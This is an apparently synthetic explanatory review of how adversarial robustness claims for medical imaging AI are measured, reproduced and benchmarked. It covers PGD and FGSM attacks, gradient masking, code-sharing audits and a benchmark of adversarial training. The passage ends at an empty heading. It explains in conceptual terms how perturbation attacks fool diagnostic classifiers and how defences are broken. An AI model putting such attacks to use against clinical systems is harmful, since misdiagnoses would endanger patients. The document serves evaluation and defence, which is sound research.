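# Reproducibility and benchmarking of adversarial robustness claims for medical imaging and clinical AI

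## What a robustness claim says and how it is checked

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to mislead it. Researchers have known since at least 2013 that image classifiers lack this ability by default. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image it had labeled correctly. The same kind of network now reads X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans, where a wrong reading can harm a patient, so papers on medical AI have begun to report how well their models withstand attacks, usually as a single percentage. That percentage is harder to check than ordinary accuracy because it depends on the attack as well as the model and images, and the researchers who publish it also chose the attack.

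### The adversarial example and its budget

A classifier f takes an image x and returns a label f(x); call the correct label y. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that stays close to x and that the classifier gets wrong. For images the usual measure of closeness is the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), which gives

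$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 means that a pixel of brightness 120 can take any value from 112 to 128, and every pixel in the image can change at once. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the label is a particular wrong one, such as "benign" for a malignant mole.

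The definition assumes that so small a change leaves the true label the same, which is less obvious for a scan than for a photograph of a dog. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the same formula for medical images, but they point out that the region that decides a diagnosis often occupies only a few pixels. A hairline fracture may differ from the bone around it by a few brightness steps. A budget that looks harmless in other images might erase the fracture, and a model would then be right to change its answer. Carlini and colleagues concede that pixel budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones, though passing is little evidence that it will withstand them.

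### How an attack searches, and how a model trains against it

Most attacks on images follow the gradient. The attacker picks a loss function L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and computes for every pixel whether a slightly brighter or a slightly darker value would raise it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard test, repeats this many times:

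$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, α is the step size, and Proj moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. For the earlier pixel of brightness 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the attack starts from a random point inside the budget, say 125. If brightening the pixel raises the loss, the first step moves it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. The other pixels have also moved by then, so the gradient may have changed direction, and the next step may lower the pixel to 126. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker checks whether the predicted label has changed and, if not, can start again from another random point. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, so it needs little computation but is much weaker.

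Adversarial training turns this search into a defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part is a search for the change δ that most worsens the current model's performance, which PGD approximates. The outer part adjusts the parameters so that the model performs well on the altered images. In practice, the training program runs the attack on each batch of images and then trains the model on the results.

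Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, and a better search may find adversarial examples that PGD missed, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound. Mądry and colleagues gave some reason to trust PGD when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

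"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack. On unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, its wide network reached 95.2% accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under attack at ε = 8, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. At the same ε, its accuracy was 64.2% against 7-step PGD images made using a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when the copy had ordinary training.

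### One claim, written out in full

For another laboratory to be able to check a robustness claim, the claim must specify everything that affects the reported accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a network labels wrist X-rays "fracture" or "no fracture". The software converts each X-ray to 256 brightness levels and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. The attacker has the model's full parameters, wants any wrong label, and may change each pixel of the resized image by at most 4/255. The attack is PGD with 40 steps of size 1/255 and five random restarts, and it succeeds on an image if any restart produces a wrong label. The test set is 1,000 images from the hospital that supplied the training data, half of them with fractures. The model labels 900 correctly before the attack and 620 under attack, so its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 62%.

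The table below changes one part at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Part changed | New setting | Reported figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | One FGSM step | 74% | The search is weaker |
| Budget | 8/255 | 28% | The attacker has more room |
| Preprocessing | Code divides pixel values by 0.25, then applies the 4/255 limit | 81% | The real budget has shrunk to 1/255 |
| Attacker's knowledge | Attack images come from a substitute model | 83% | Many of them do not carry over |
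| Data | X-rays from a second hospital | 54% | The images differ from the training data |
| Number of images | 100 | 66% | The margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 9 |
| Metric | Attack success rate | 31% | 280 of the 900 images first labelled correctly |

The preprocessing change is the easiest to miss, because a paper could report "ε = 4/255" in both cases. The success rate also depends on whether the model must have labelled the original image correctly, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this. Counting every wrong label and dividing by all 1,000 images gives a success rate of 38% for the same model under the same attack.

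The mix of diagnoses also matters, and more in medicine than with everyday photographs, because disease is usually rarer than health. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 X-rays showed no fracture. A model that always answered "no fracture" would score 80% both without an attack and under any attack at any budget. Training can produce such a model. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse into predicting a single class when they trained them against PGD.

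### What the attacker knows

The threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's full parameters, as PGD requires. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs, as an outsider might with an online diagnostic service. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target. Definitions of "black-box" vary. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses it for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, with or without query access, and uses "gray-box" for everything between that and white-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Some papers use "black-box" only for transfer attacks.

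Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests even where no real attacker would have access to the model's parameters. They reason from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows the method. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

An attacker with full knowledge also knows the defence. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Carlini and colleagues regard results from any other attack as close to worthless, because existing attacks with default settings were tuned for earlier defences. Even adaptive tests often fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen peer-reviewed defences from leading machine learning conferences, nearly all of which had been tested adaptively, and reduced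 the accuracy of every one substantially below its published figure. They needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs without tuning, is therefore no substitute for an adaptive attack.

Weak tests usually overstate a defence's robustness because of gradient masking, in which the attack fails to find adversarial examples that exist. Suppose a hospital's software rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 8 before the model sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The model looks robust, but larger changes within the budget can still fool it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found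 that seven of nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference depended on such effects. To attack a step such as rounding, they run it normally on the forward pass but compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. For a defence with random parts, they average the gradient over many random draws. With these methods they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues held up, with 47% accuracy.

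Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients: one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones; attacks without access to the gradient succeed more often than white-box attacks; attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success; random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none; and a larger budget does not raise the success rate. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that gradients were not obfuscated. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs cannot support a conclusive test.

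### Attacks, noise and new scanners

Papers sometimes use the word "robust" for resistance to image noise, a new scanner, or a deliberate attack, though a hospital is more likely to meet the first two. Noise and scanner changes are accidental, and their effect is averaged over many images, whereas an attacker searches for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it directly.

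A model tested against attacks still needs testing on new equipment. A new scanner can change contrast or sharpness across the whole image, shifting pixel values by far more than 8/255, so its images fall outside the set that the attack explored. Accuracy on the new scanner therefore cannot be inferred from a robust accuracy of 62% at 4/255, or vice versa.

Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) brought this distinction into medical imaging early, in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*. They say they were the first to explore adversarial examples in the field, and they used them as a benchmark to compare models that ordinary test scores could not separate. For one task, they trained three networks to outline structures in brain MRI scans and scored them with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match. Two of them, the standard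 designs UNet and DenseNet, scored 0.862 and 0.861 on clean scans. With noise typical of MRI, they scored 0.759 and 0.848. On adversarial examples that altered the scans by a similar amount, as measured by an index of image similarity, they averaged 0.453 and 0.667.

The contrast between noise and attack is convincing because the researchers matched the two for similarity. The rankings deserve more caution. The brain dataset had 27 scans, of which only five or six were used for testing. In a second task, on photographs of skin lesions, each network's accuracy is averaged over several attacks, although an attacker would use the most effective one. MobileNet, a compact network, averaged 56.4% accuracy but fell to between 21.3% and 33.5% against FGSM images. All the attacks were transfer attacks, and Paschali and colleagues described the changes by image similarity (0.97 to 0.99) without a numerical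 ε, so a later laboratory cannot match the perturbation size in its own attack.

### Three ways to repeat a result

McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, distinguished technical, statistical and conceptual replicability. Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos (2022), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging*, keep these three kinds but call the first "exact", and add a separate kind for measurements that should agree when the same patient is scanned twice.

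Technical reproducibility means getting the same numbers from the same code and data. For the wrist model, a second laboratory would run the original attack on the original model and count 620 images again. Colliot and colleagues say that reproducing any imaging model's results takes the data splits, the random seeds, the software and hardware versions and the preprocessing code, preferably with the trained model as well. They add that even a paper on public data must name the scans it used. Reproducing a robustness claim also takes the attack code and its random seeds, because PGD starts from a random point. Checking a claim takes much longer when code is missing. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defences in their 2018 study as they spent testing them.

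Statistical reproducibility means getting equivalent numbers with new random seeds or resampled data. The second laboratory would retrain the wrist model several times, draw fresh test images from the same hospital, and perhaps find 59%, 61% and 64%. With that much variation, a rival defence's two-point lead over the original in a single run would not show that it was better.

Conceptual reproducibility means the claim holds on new but comparable data, models or tasks, such as X-rays from a second hospital. A drop to 54% there would narrow the claim without making the first figure false. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, doubt that medical AI always needs conceptual reproducibility, because a model that works only for one group of patients can still be useful to them. They put technical reproducibility first, since without the code and data nobody can find out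 where a model stops working. They also note that preprocessing choices make published results differ even when the task and dataset are the same.

A stronger attack can undermine a robustness claim in a different way from a test at a second hospital. The claim that a model keeps 62% accuracy at 4/255 covers every attack within that budget, so a new attack that lowers accuracy to 20% on the same images refutes it. Technical reproducibility does not prevent this, because rerunning a weak attack gives the same inflated accuracy. The source code for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke was available, publicly or on request. Rerunning the original tests would have confirmed the original figures, and Tramèr and colleagues found the errors only because they used the code to build different attacks.

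## How much of the research is medical and how much releases its code

Checking medical robustness claims as Tramèr and colleagues checked thirteen defences first requires finding the papers and their code. Nobody has directly counted how many adversarial robustness papers are medical or how many of those release code. Lists of adversarial papers are not broken down by field, and audits of medical code do not report robustness papers separately.

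### The medical share of adversarial research

Nicholas Carlini, lead author of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, kept the best-known list of adversarial example papers. Carlini (2018) called the list "unfiltered", and by November 2019 it had more than 1,000 papers. He stopped updating it in September 2025, and Waseda University announced a continuation on its *New pages*, which a program updates every week from the preprint server arXiv. By September 1, 2026, the continuation had added 2,806 entries to the original 13,697, for a total of about 16,500.

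The Waseda group selects papers with a classifier that it trained on Carlini's list. The classifier scores each submission by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and the continuation shows every paper that scores at least 40%. On papers held back from training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.998, meaning it ranked an adversarial paper above an unrelated one 99.8% of the time. Some unrelated papers are still included, since arXiv receives far more of them than adversarial ones. The 226 papers for August 2026 include one on attacks against chest X-ray images, along with a study of web firewalls and many papers on tricking chatbots into breaking their rules. The total therefore overstates the number of papers about altered images.

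Neither list sorts papers by application, and no published count of their medical entries appears to exist. Searching titles for words such as "medical", "X-ray", "MRI" and "retina" would give a rough figure, but it would miss a general defence whose developers also tested it on skin photographs. Searching abstracts would work better, and Lorenz (2024) maintains a similar list with a data file that includes them. If 25 of 500 randomly chosen abstracts were medical, the estimated medical share would be 5%, give or take about two points. This estimate would still miss papers that appeared only in clinical journals, because all these lists draw on arXiv.

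Reviews of medical attacks do not show what share of the research is medical, because they collect medical papers without counting the rest of the field. *Adversarial attacks in radiology*, by Sorin, Soffer and colleagues, is a systematic review whose index terms include chest X-ray classification, mammography, brain MRI and abdominal CT. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, searched Google Scholar, Google and PubMed for words such as "retina" and "fundus" combined with "adversarial attacks", and included open-access papers published after 2018. Such reviews cannot be added together because they use different search engines and cut-off dates. Dong and colleagues cite four earlier surveys of medical attacks and defences, so the topic is established, but its size relative to the 16,500 papers is unknown.

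### Code sharing across healthcare AI

Wu and colleagues made the largest count of code sharing in healthcare AI. They collected 635 papers from three specialist conferences and 2,404 entries from PubMed, then removed conference papers with incomplete records and PubMed papers without open full text. This left 528 conference papers and 2,082 PubMed papers, all from 2018 to 2024. The PubMed search required both an AI term and a clinical term such as "healthcare" or "electronic health record". It would miss a paper on tumour detection in MRI that used none of the clinical terms, so the sample covers only part of medical imaging.

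A program then searched the main text of each paper, excluding references, for mentions of GitHub, GitLab, Zenodo or Colab, which host code. It counted a paper as sharing code if the text mentioned any of them even once. For data, the program looked for the names of well-known public collections, such as the MIMIC intensive care records, and consulted Papers With Code, a site that links papers to datasets.

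By this method, 74% of the papers relied on private data or did not share code. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers mentioned a code host, and that share barely changed over the seven years. The share rose at the conferences, but at least 58% of recent papers at one of them, Machine Learning for Healthcare, still had no code link in the main text. About 25% of PubMed papers mentioned a public dataset, compared with 60% to 70% of conference papers. Code sharing was least common in papers on electronic health records and most common in papers on biomedicine, such as genomics.

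Wu and colleagues checked the program by reading 30 papers themselves. Seven of them (23%) shared code, and the program also flagged seven. They reported precision and recall of 71% each, which means that the program found five of the seven, missed two and wrongly flagged two others, so the errors cancelled and the overall rate was right. With only 30 papers, the check is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 41%. The program did worse at detecting public data. Of the 15 papers that used public data, it found nine, and it wrongly flagged one other.

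The 74% figure is hard to reconcile with the figures for each venue type. If 26% of the 2,610 papers had both public data and code, that would be about 680 papers. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers linked code, which is at most 416. Even if all of those also used public data, about half of the conference papers would need both. That is possible but unlikely, since only a quarter of PubMed papers mentioned a public dataset. The separate rates for journals and conferences are safer to rely on than the combined one.

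An earlier review by McDermott and colleagues, as reported by Moassefi and colleagues, also found that healthcare papers lagged behind other machine learning papers in releasing code and using public data. It covered 511 papers from 2017 to 2019. About 21% of the papers on machine learning for health released code, compared with 39% in computer vision and 48% in language processing. About 55% of the health papers used public data, compared with more than 90% in the other two fields. Patient privacy explains much of the difference in data but little of the difference in code, because code can usually be shared without exposing anyone, as Wu and colleagues note.

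### Audits of medical imaging papers

Studies of medical imaging papers are closer to the subject of most medical attack papers, and much of the counting in them was done by people instead of keyword programs. *Reproducibility of Deep Learning Algorithms Developed for Medical Imaging Analysis* (Moassefi, Rouzrokh and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 papers published in one specialist journal between January 2020 and January 2022. Two reviewers read each paper and a third settled disagreements. Only four papers shared code according to the article's results, or five according to its abstract. Papers rarely listed which images were used for training and which for testing, or explained how the network's parameters were initialised.

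*Code and Data Sharing Practices in the Radiology Artificial Intelligence Literature* (Venkatesh, Santomartino and colleagues, 2022) checked 218 articles published from 2017 to 2021 in the journals of the Radiological Society of North America. About a third shared code, according to the trade publication Radiology Business, but Moassefi and colleagues report that only 24 (11%) shared code with enough documentation to count as reproducible. For neuroradiology, *Artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* (Khosravi and Schweitzer, 2023) reports that less than a third of articles share code and adequately document their methods. That figure comes from earlier studies of radiology, not a separate count of neuroradiology papers, although the paper adds that neuroradiology accounts for most of the articles that share code.

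Other audits cover particular methods or diseases. *Towards reproducible radiomics research* concerns radiomics, in which software computes numerical features such as texture and shape from a scan and a model uses them to make a prediction. *Radiology artificial intelligence* systematically reviews more than 500 studies across radiology. *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment* (Vazquez, Rojas-García et al., 2025) reviews 153 studies of cervical cancer, most of which used images. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) examines 268 studies from five leading radiology journals in 2022, of which 113 used deep learning.

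| Audit | Papers counted | Public code | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2,082 healthcare AI papers in PubMed, 2018–2024 | Under 20% (any mention of a code host) | About 25% (any mention of a known dataset) |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | 218 radiology AI articles, 2017–2021 | 11% with sufficient documentation | Not given here |
| *Radiology artificial intelligence* | More than 500 radiology AI studies | 14% (code or model) | 38% |
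| Lee and colleagues | 113 deep learning studies in radiology, 2022 | 22% (training code) | Not counted |
| Moassefi and colleagues | 80 deep learning papers in one imaging journal, 2020–2022 | 5% or 6% | 44% |
| *Towards reproducible radiomics research* | 257 radiomics articles, 2021–2022 | 8% | 6% |
| Vazquez and colleagues | 153 cervical cancer studies, 2015–2025 | 4% | 13% |

The share of papers that released code ranges from 4% to 22%, partly because the reviews defined release differently. A keyword search counts any mention of GitHub, whereas Venkatesh and colleagues counted only code with documentation to get their 11%. The journals and years also differ, so the table cannot show whether cervical cancer researchers share less code than other radiology researchers. In every sample, only a small minority of papers released code, whichever definition the reviewers used.

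Public data is more common than public code in most of these samples. However, *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* cites an earlier count in which researchers had released only 1 of 161 private datasets in AI for radiology and nuclear medicine. Seven of the 257 radiomics articles shared both code and data.

The audits can themselves be hard to check. *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports that eight of 70 studies, or 27%, released code or models, but eight is 27% of 30. Adding the review's other two groups, six studies that offered materials on request and 16 that offered nothing, also gives a total of 30. The true rate could be 27% or 11%, depending on whether the correct total is 30 or 70.

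### Why a link is only an upper bound

Wu and colleagues treat a link to a code host as an upper bound on technical reproducibility, because the linked code may be incomplete, fail to run, contain errors or belong to a different method. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) gives examples from research on detecting scans that a model has outlined badly. Six of the earlier works it lists came with no code, and only two had complete code. One team released only an early version of its experiment code, which came from a previous publication and covered fewer methods. Another released the network's architecture but not the data loading and preparation code, which was an important part of the work. A keyword search would put all the works with a link in the same category.

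Lee and colleagues applied a stricter test by asking whether another researcher could run the trained model on new images. For deep learning, this normally required the model's learned parameters (weights) and the code for running it. They checked for broken links, empty repositories and corrupted code rather than relying on a paper's statement that code was available. Of the 113 deep learning studies, 13 (11.5%) passed, about half as many as had released training code. When they also required that the preprocessing use only open-source software, 11 remained. None of the 17 deep learning studies of X-rays, mammograms and similar projection images had a usable model.

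Statistical models were available much more often, because a reader can rebuild a regression from the formula printed in the article. Lee and colleagues could obtain 88 of 120 such models. A deep network has far too many parameters to print, so its developers have to upload it.

Releasing the weights matters more in robustness research than in most research, because two networks trained with the same code can respond differently to a white-box attack. Suppose the developers of the wrist X-ray model in the earlier example released their training code but not the trained network. A second laboratory would have to train a new one, and might measure 57% robust accuracy where the paper reported 62%. It could not tell whether the gap came from the retrained network, a different attack setting or a mistake in the original test. With the original weights and attack code, it could rerun the test exactly.

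This is why Carlini and colleagues ask for both. They argue that a conference paper of about eight pages often cannot specify a defence completely, so the source code is the definitive account. They want researchers to release the same model they evaluated, because comparisons with a different one would be inexact. They also recommend a one-line script that runs the whole defence on a given input. The script would include the preprocessing, which can change the real budget, as it did in the wrist example.

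Requiring authors to share code can increase the number of code links without making the models usable. Wu and colleagues found that conferences with code-sharing mandates had substantially higher sharing rates than journals. Lee and colleagues name *Radiology* as a leading journal with such a mandate, yet only two of its 21 deep learning studies from 2022 had a usable model. If the mandate already covered those papers, it did not ensure that outsiders could test the models.

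Counting links can also miss code that exists. The code and data for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of transfer attacks on medical imaging models, are on the Open Science Framework, which is not one of the four hosts that Wu and colleagues searched for. Their program would count the paper as sharing code only if its text named one of those four. Some researchers also send code only on request. A stranger may not be able to reproduce every paper that has a link, but the share of papers with links may still be lower than the share with working code somewhere.

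### Code release in medical robustness papers

Searches of PubMed and arXiv found no audit of code release among medical adversarial robustness papers. The closest equivalent in general robustness research is a table in *Auto-ART* (2026), which grades papers on a three-point scale. The lowest grade is for work that is only partly reproducible, for instance because its code has little documentation, and the highest is for work with code, data and configuration files. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, and a test of more than 50 defences by Croce and Hein received the highest grade. Both are influential general works, so their grades are a poor guide to ordinary medical papers.

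A larger comparison from outside medicine comes from security research. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviews defences built with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. Most of these defences detect intrusions, malware or fraud and have little to do with adversarial examples. The current version of the review covers papers from January 2021 to June 2026, of which 231 report original experiments. Only 7.4% of the 231 had public code or other materials released by their authors, and 6.9% repeated their runs.

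The low rate suggests that poor sharing is not unique to medicine or due only to patient privacy. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues also looked for pairs of results from different studies that they could compare fairly. Of 150 candidate pairs, none used equivalent data splits and preprocessing, and six compared a study with itself. About two-thirds of the publications in the review stated only a general threat or none at all. Medical robustness papers may do better, since a paper about attacks has to describe some kind of attacker, but the number of repositories does not show whether they do.

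Medical robustness papers may share code more often than the imaging papers in the table, because many of their authors come from machine learning, where sharing was already more common in 2017 to 2019, and because public image collections make the data easier to release. But what they share may be less usable, since they also have attack code to release. None of the audits in the table checked for attack code, so a paper could pass all of them and still leave out the attack settings behind its main result.

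A direct audit could be small. If about 20% of medical robustness papers released usable code, a random sample of roughly 250 papers would estimate the share to within five points. Reviewers would have to check each repository for the trained weights, the attack code with its budget, the preprocessing and the list of test images. They would also have to run the code for at least some of the papers, because a repository with all four parts may still not reproduce the published robust accuracy.

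## A benchmark of adversarial training on eye and skin images

Researchers who publish a defence for medical images usually choose their own data, attacks and budget, so readers can rarely compare published robust accuracies. Dong and colleagues tried to fix this in their survey by training the same networks with several defences and attacking all of them in the same way. They offered the results as a benchmark for later work. The benchmark covers only adversarial training, which they regard as the most effective defence. The survey also tests networks that outline lesions and a model that links X-rays to text, but most of the benchmark concerns classification.

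### Data, training and attacks

The eye images come from Messidor, a database of 1,200 photographs of the retina graded for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels) from 0, meaning none, to 3. Dong and colleagues randomly chose 960 for training, which leaves 240 for testing. The skin images come from the 2017 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which has 2,750 magnified photographs of melanomas, ordinary moles (nevi) and seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths). The challenge assigns 2,000 of them to training. The published accuracies fit a test set of the remaining 750, because a score of 64.9% matches 487 of 750 images but no whole number out of the 600 in the challenge's official test set. Each task has a binary (two-class) version and a multi-class version with all the grades or diagnoses.

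The main network is ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier. Dong and colleagues trained it for 100 passes through the training images, once in the standard way and once with each of five kinds of adversarial training. PGD-AT is the procedure of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when an attack changes the prediction:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(y, f(x)\big) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

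CE is the ordinary training loss, KL measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and a larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. MART gives extra weight to images that the network already gets wrong. To limit the loss of clean accuracy, HAT adds "helper" images that exceed the budget and take their labels from a normally trained network. MPAdvT (multi-perturbations adversarial training) mixes several perturbations and was designed for diagnostic models.

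The white-box attacks were FGSM, 20-step PGD, CW, the Stabilized Medical Attack (SMA) and AutoAttack. CW, by Carlini and Wagner, is designed to push a wrong label's score above the right one's, and SMA is designed for medical images. Dong and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which is a query attack, and several transfer attacks built on MobileNetV2, a small network. Every attack used budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

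### What the benchmark found

The table gives accuracy in percent on the binary tasks, before an attack and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Eye, clean | Eye, attacked | Skin, clean | Skin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.3 | 0.0 | 64.9 | 1.6 |
| PGD-AT | 58.8 | 42.1 | 61.2 | 34.8 |
| TRADES | 62.1 | 25.4 | 62.3 | 18.9 |
| MART | 55.0 | 49.2 | 61.1 | 32.3 |
| MPAdvT | 59.5 | 42.7 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
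| HAT | 62.5 | 20.0 | 68.6 | 22.3 |

The standard network fails almost completely under attack, and a budget of 1/255 already cuts its accuracy to 12.8% on the eye images. Adversarial training restores part of the accuracy under attack but usually lowers clean accuracy, by as much as 16 points for MART on the eye images. Dong and colleagues conclude that PGD-AT and MART are more robust than TRADES and HAT for medical classification, and suggest that the difference comes from how each method generates adversarial examples during training. They also find that the multi-class versions are harder to defend than the binary ones, which most medical defence papers focus on.

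AutoAttack's results differed most from PGD's on the undefended networks. At 8/255, the standard skin network kept 12.8% accuracy against PGD but only 1.6% against AutoAttack, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 84 of the 750 images. The PGD-AT network on the same task had almost the same accuracy against both attacks, 35.1% for PGD and 34.8% for AutoAttack.

For chest X-rays, Dong and colleagues sampled 10,000 images from ChestX-ray14, a database labelled for 14 findings, and kept 2,000 for testing. They report AUC in percent, so 50 is no better than chance. The standard network scored 71.0 on clean images and 11.7 under PGD at 8/255, which means the attack had largely reversed the ranking. PGD-AT raised the attacked score to 35.5, still worse than chance, although it scored 62.6 at 2/255. When they trained with a smaller budget of 4/255, the clean score rose to 73.6, above standard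 training. They attribute the gain to the similarity of medical images to one another, saying that small perturbations work like extra training data.

That explanation is plausible, but the 2.6-point gain depends on few patients for the rarer findings. ChestX-ray14 labels only 227 of its 112,120 images as hernia, so a test set with the same proportions would contain about four hernia images. If the reported AUC is an average over the 14 findings, one badly ranked hernia patient could change it by almost two points.

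### What 240 images can settle

On the binary eye task PGD-AT kept 42.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is 101 of 240 images. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.421 \times 0.579}{240}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 6 points, so the data are compatible with a true robust accuracy anywhere from 36% to 48%. MPAdvT scored 42.7%. Its lead over PGD-AT is about one and a half images. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of 240 images, the margin of error on the difference between them would be nearly 9 points.

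However, both networks were tested on the same 240 images, which allows a tighter comparison. Some photographs are blurred or borderline, and both networks probably get them wrong. Separate intervals count this shared difficulty as noise in each score, but it cancels out of the difference. A paired test, such as McNemar's, therefore uses only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that MPAdvT alone was right on 12 images and PGD-AT alone on 11. The margin of error on the difference would fall to about 4 points, because only those 23 images contribute to it, but a 12 to 11 split would still be consistent with chance.

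In a single run on this test set, a lead must also be at least 2.5 points, or six of the 240 images, to be significant under the paired test. Even if one network wins every disagreement, it needs at least six of them to reach the usual 5% level, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time.

Some of the larger gaps are significant by either method. PGD-AT got 40 more images right under attack than TRADES and 53 more than HAT. MART's lead of 17 images over PGD-AT is less certain. Separate intervals do not establish it, and a paired test would do so only if the two networks' results differed on fewer than about 70 images. That test requires each network's answer to each image, which the published tables do not include.

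The calculation also accounts only for variation from the choice of test images. Dong and colleagues do not report how much their scores vary between training runs.

### The ranking on other networks

Dong's group repeated the multi-class tests on MobileNetV2 and on Wide-ResNet-28-10, which is much larger than ResNet-18. The table compares robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Eye, MobileNetV2 | Eye, ResNet-18 | Eye, Wide-ResNet | Skin, MobileNetV2 | Skin, ResNet-18 | Skin, Wide-ResNet |
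|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 24.2 | 28.3 | 41.5 | 23.2 | 20.9 | 31.8 |
| TRADES | 25.0 | 12.5 | 42.8 | 23.7 | 12.7 | 32.3 |
| MART | 26.8 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 33.8 |
| MPAdvT | 27.0 | 29.8 | 43.7 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 34.0 |
| HAT | 27.5 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 27.3 | 12.5 | 34.7 |

HAT is the worst method on ResNet-18 and the best on the other two networks. On the eye images, MART ranks first on ResNet-18 and last on Wide-ResNet. The conclusion that PGD-AT and MART beat TRADES and HAT therefore holds only for ResNet-18. On Wide-ResNet, the five methods are within 3.6 points of each other on the eye images and within 2.9 on the skin images, so a single run is not enough to rank them.

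Dong and colleagues instead conclude that robustness grows with network size, which these results only partly support. Wide-ResNet beats MobileNetV2 in every row, but MobileNetV2 also beats the larger ResNet-18 with all five methods on the skin images and with two on the eye images. With HAT, ResNet-18 correctly classified only four of 240 eye images (1.7%) under attack, against 27.5% for a smaller network and 43.9% for a larger one. This suggests a problem with that training run, such as an unsuitable setting, and is weak evidence about HAT itself.

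### Always giving the commonest answer

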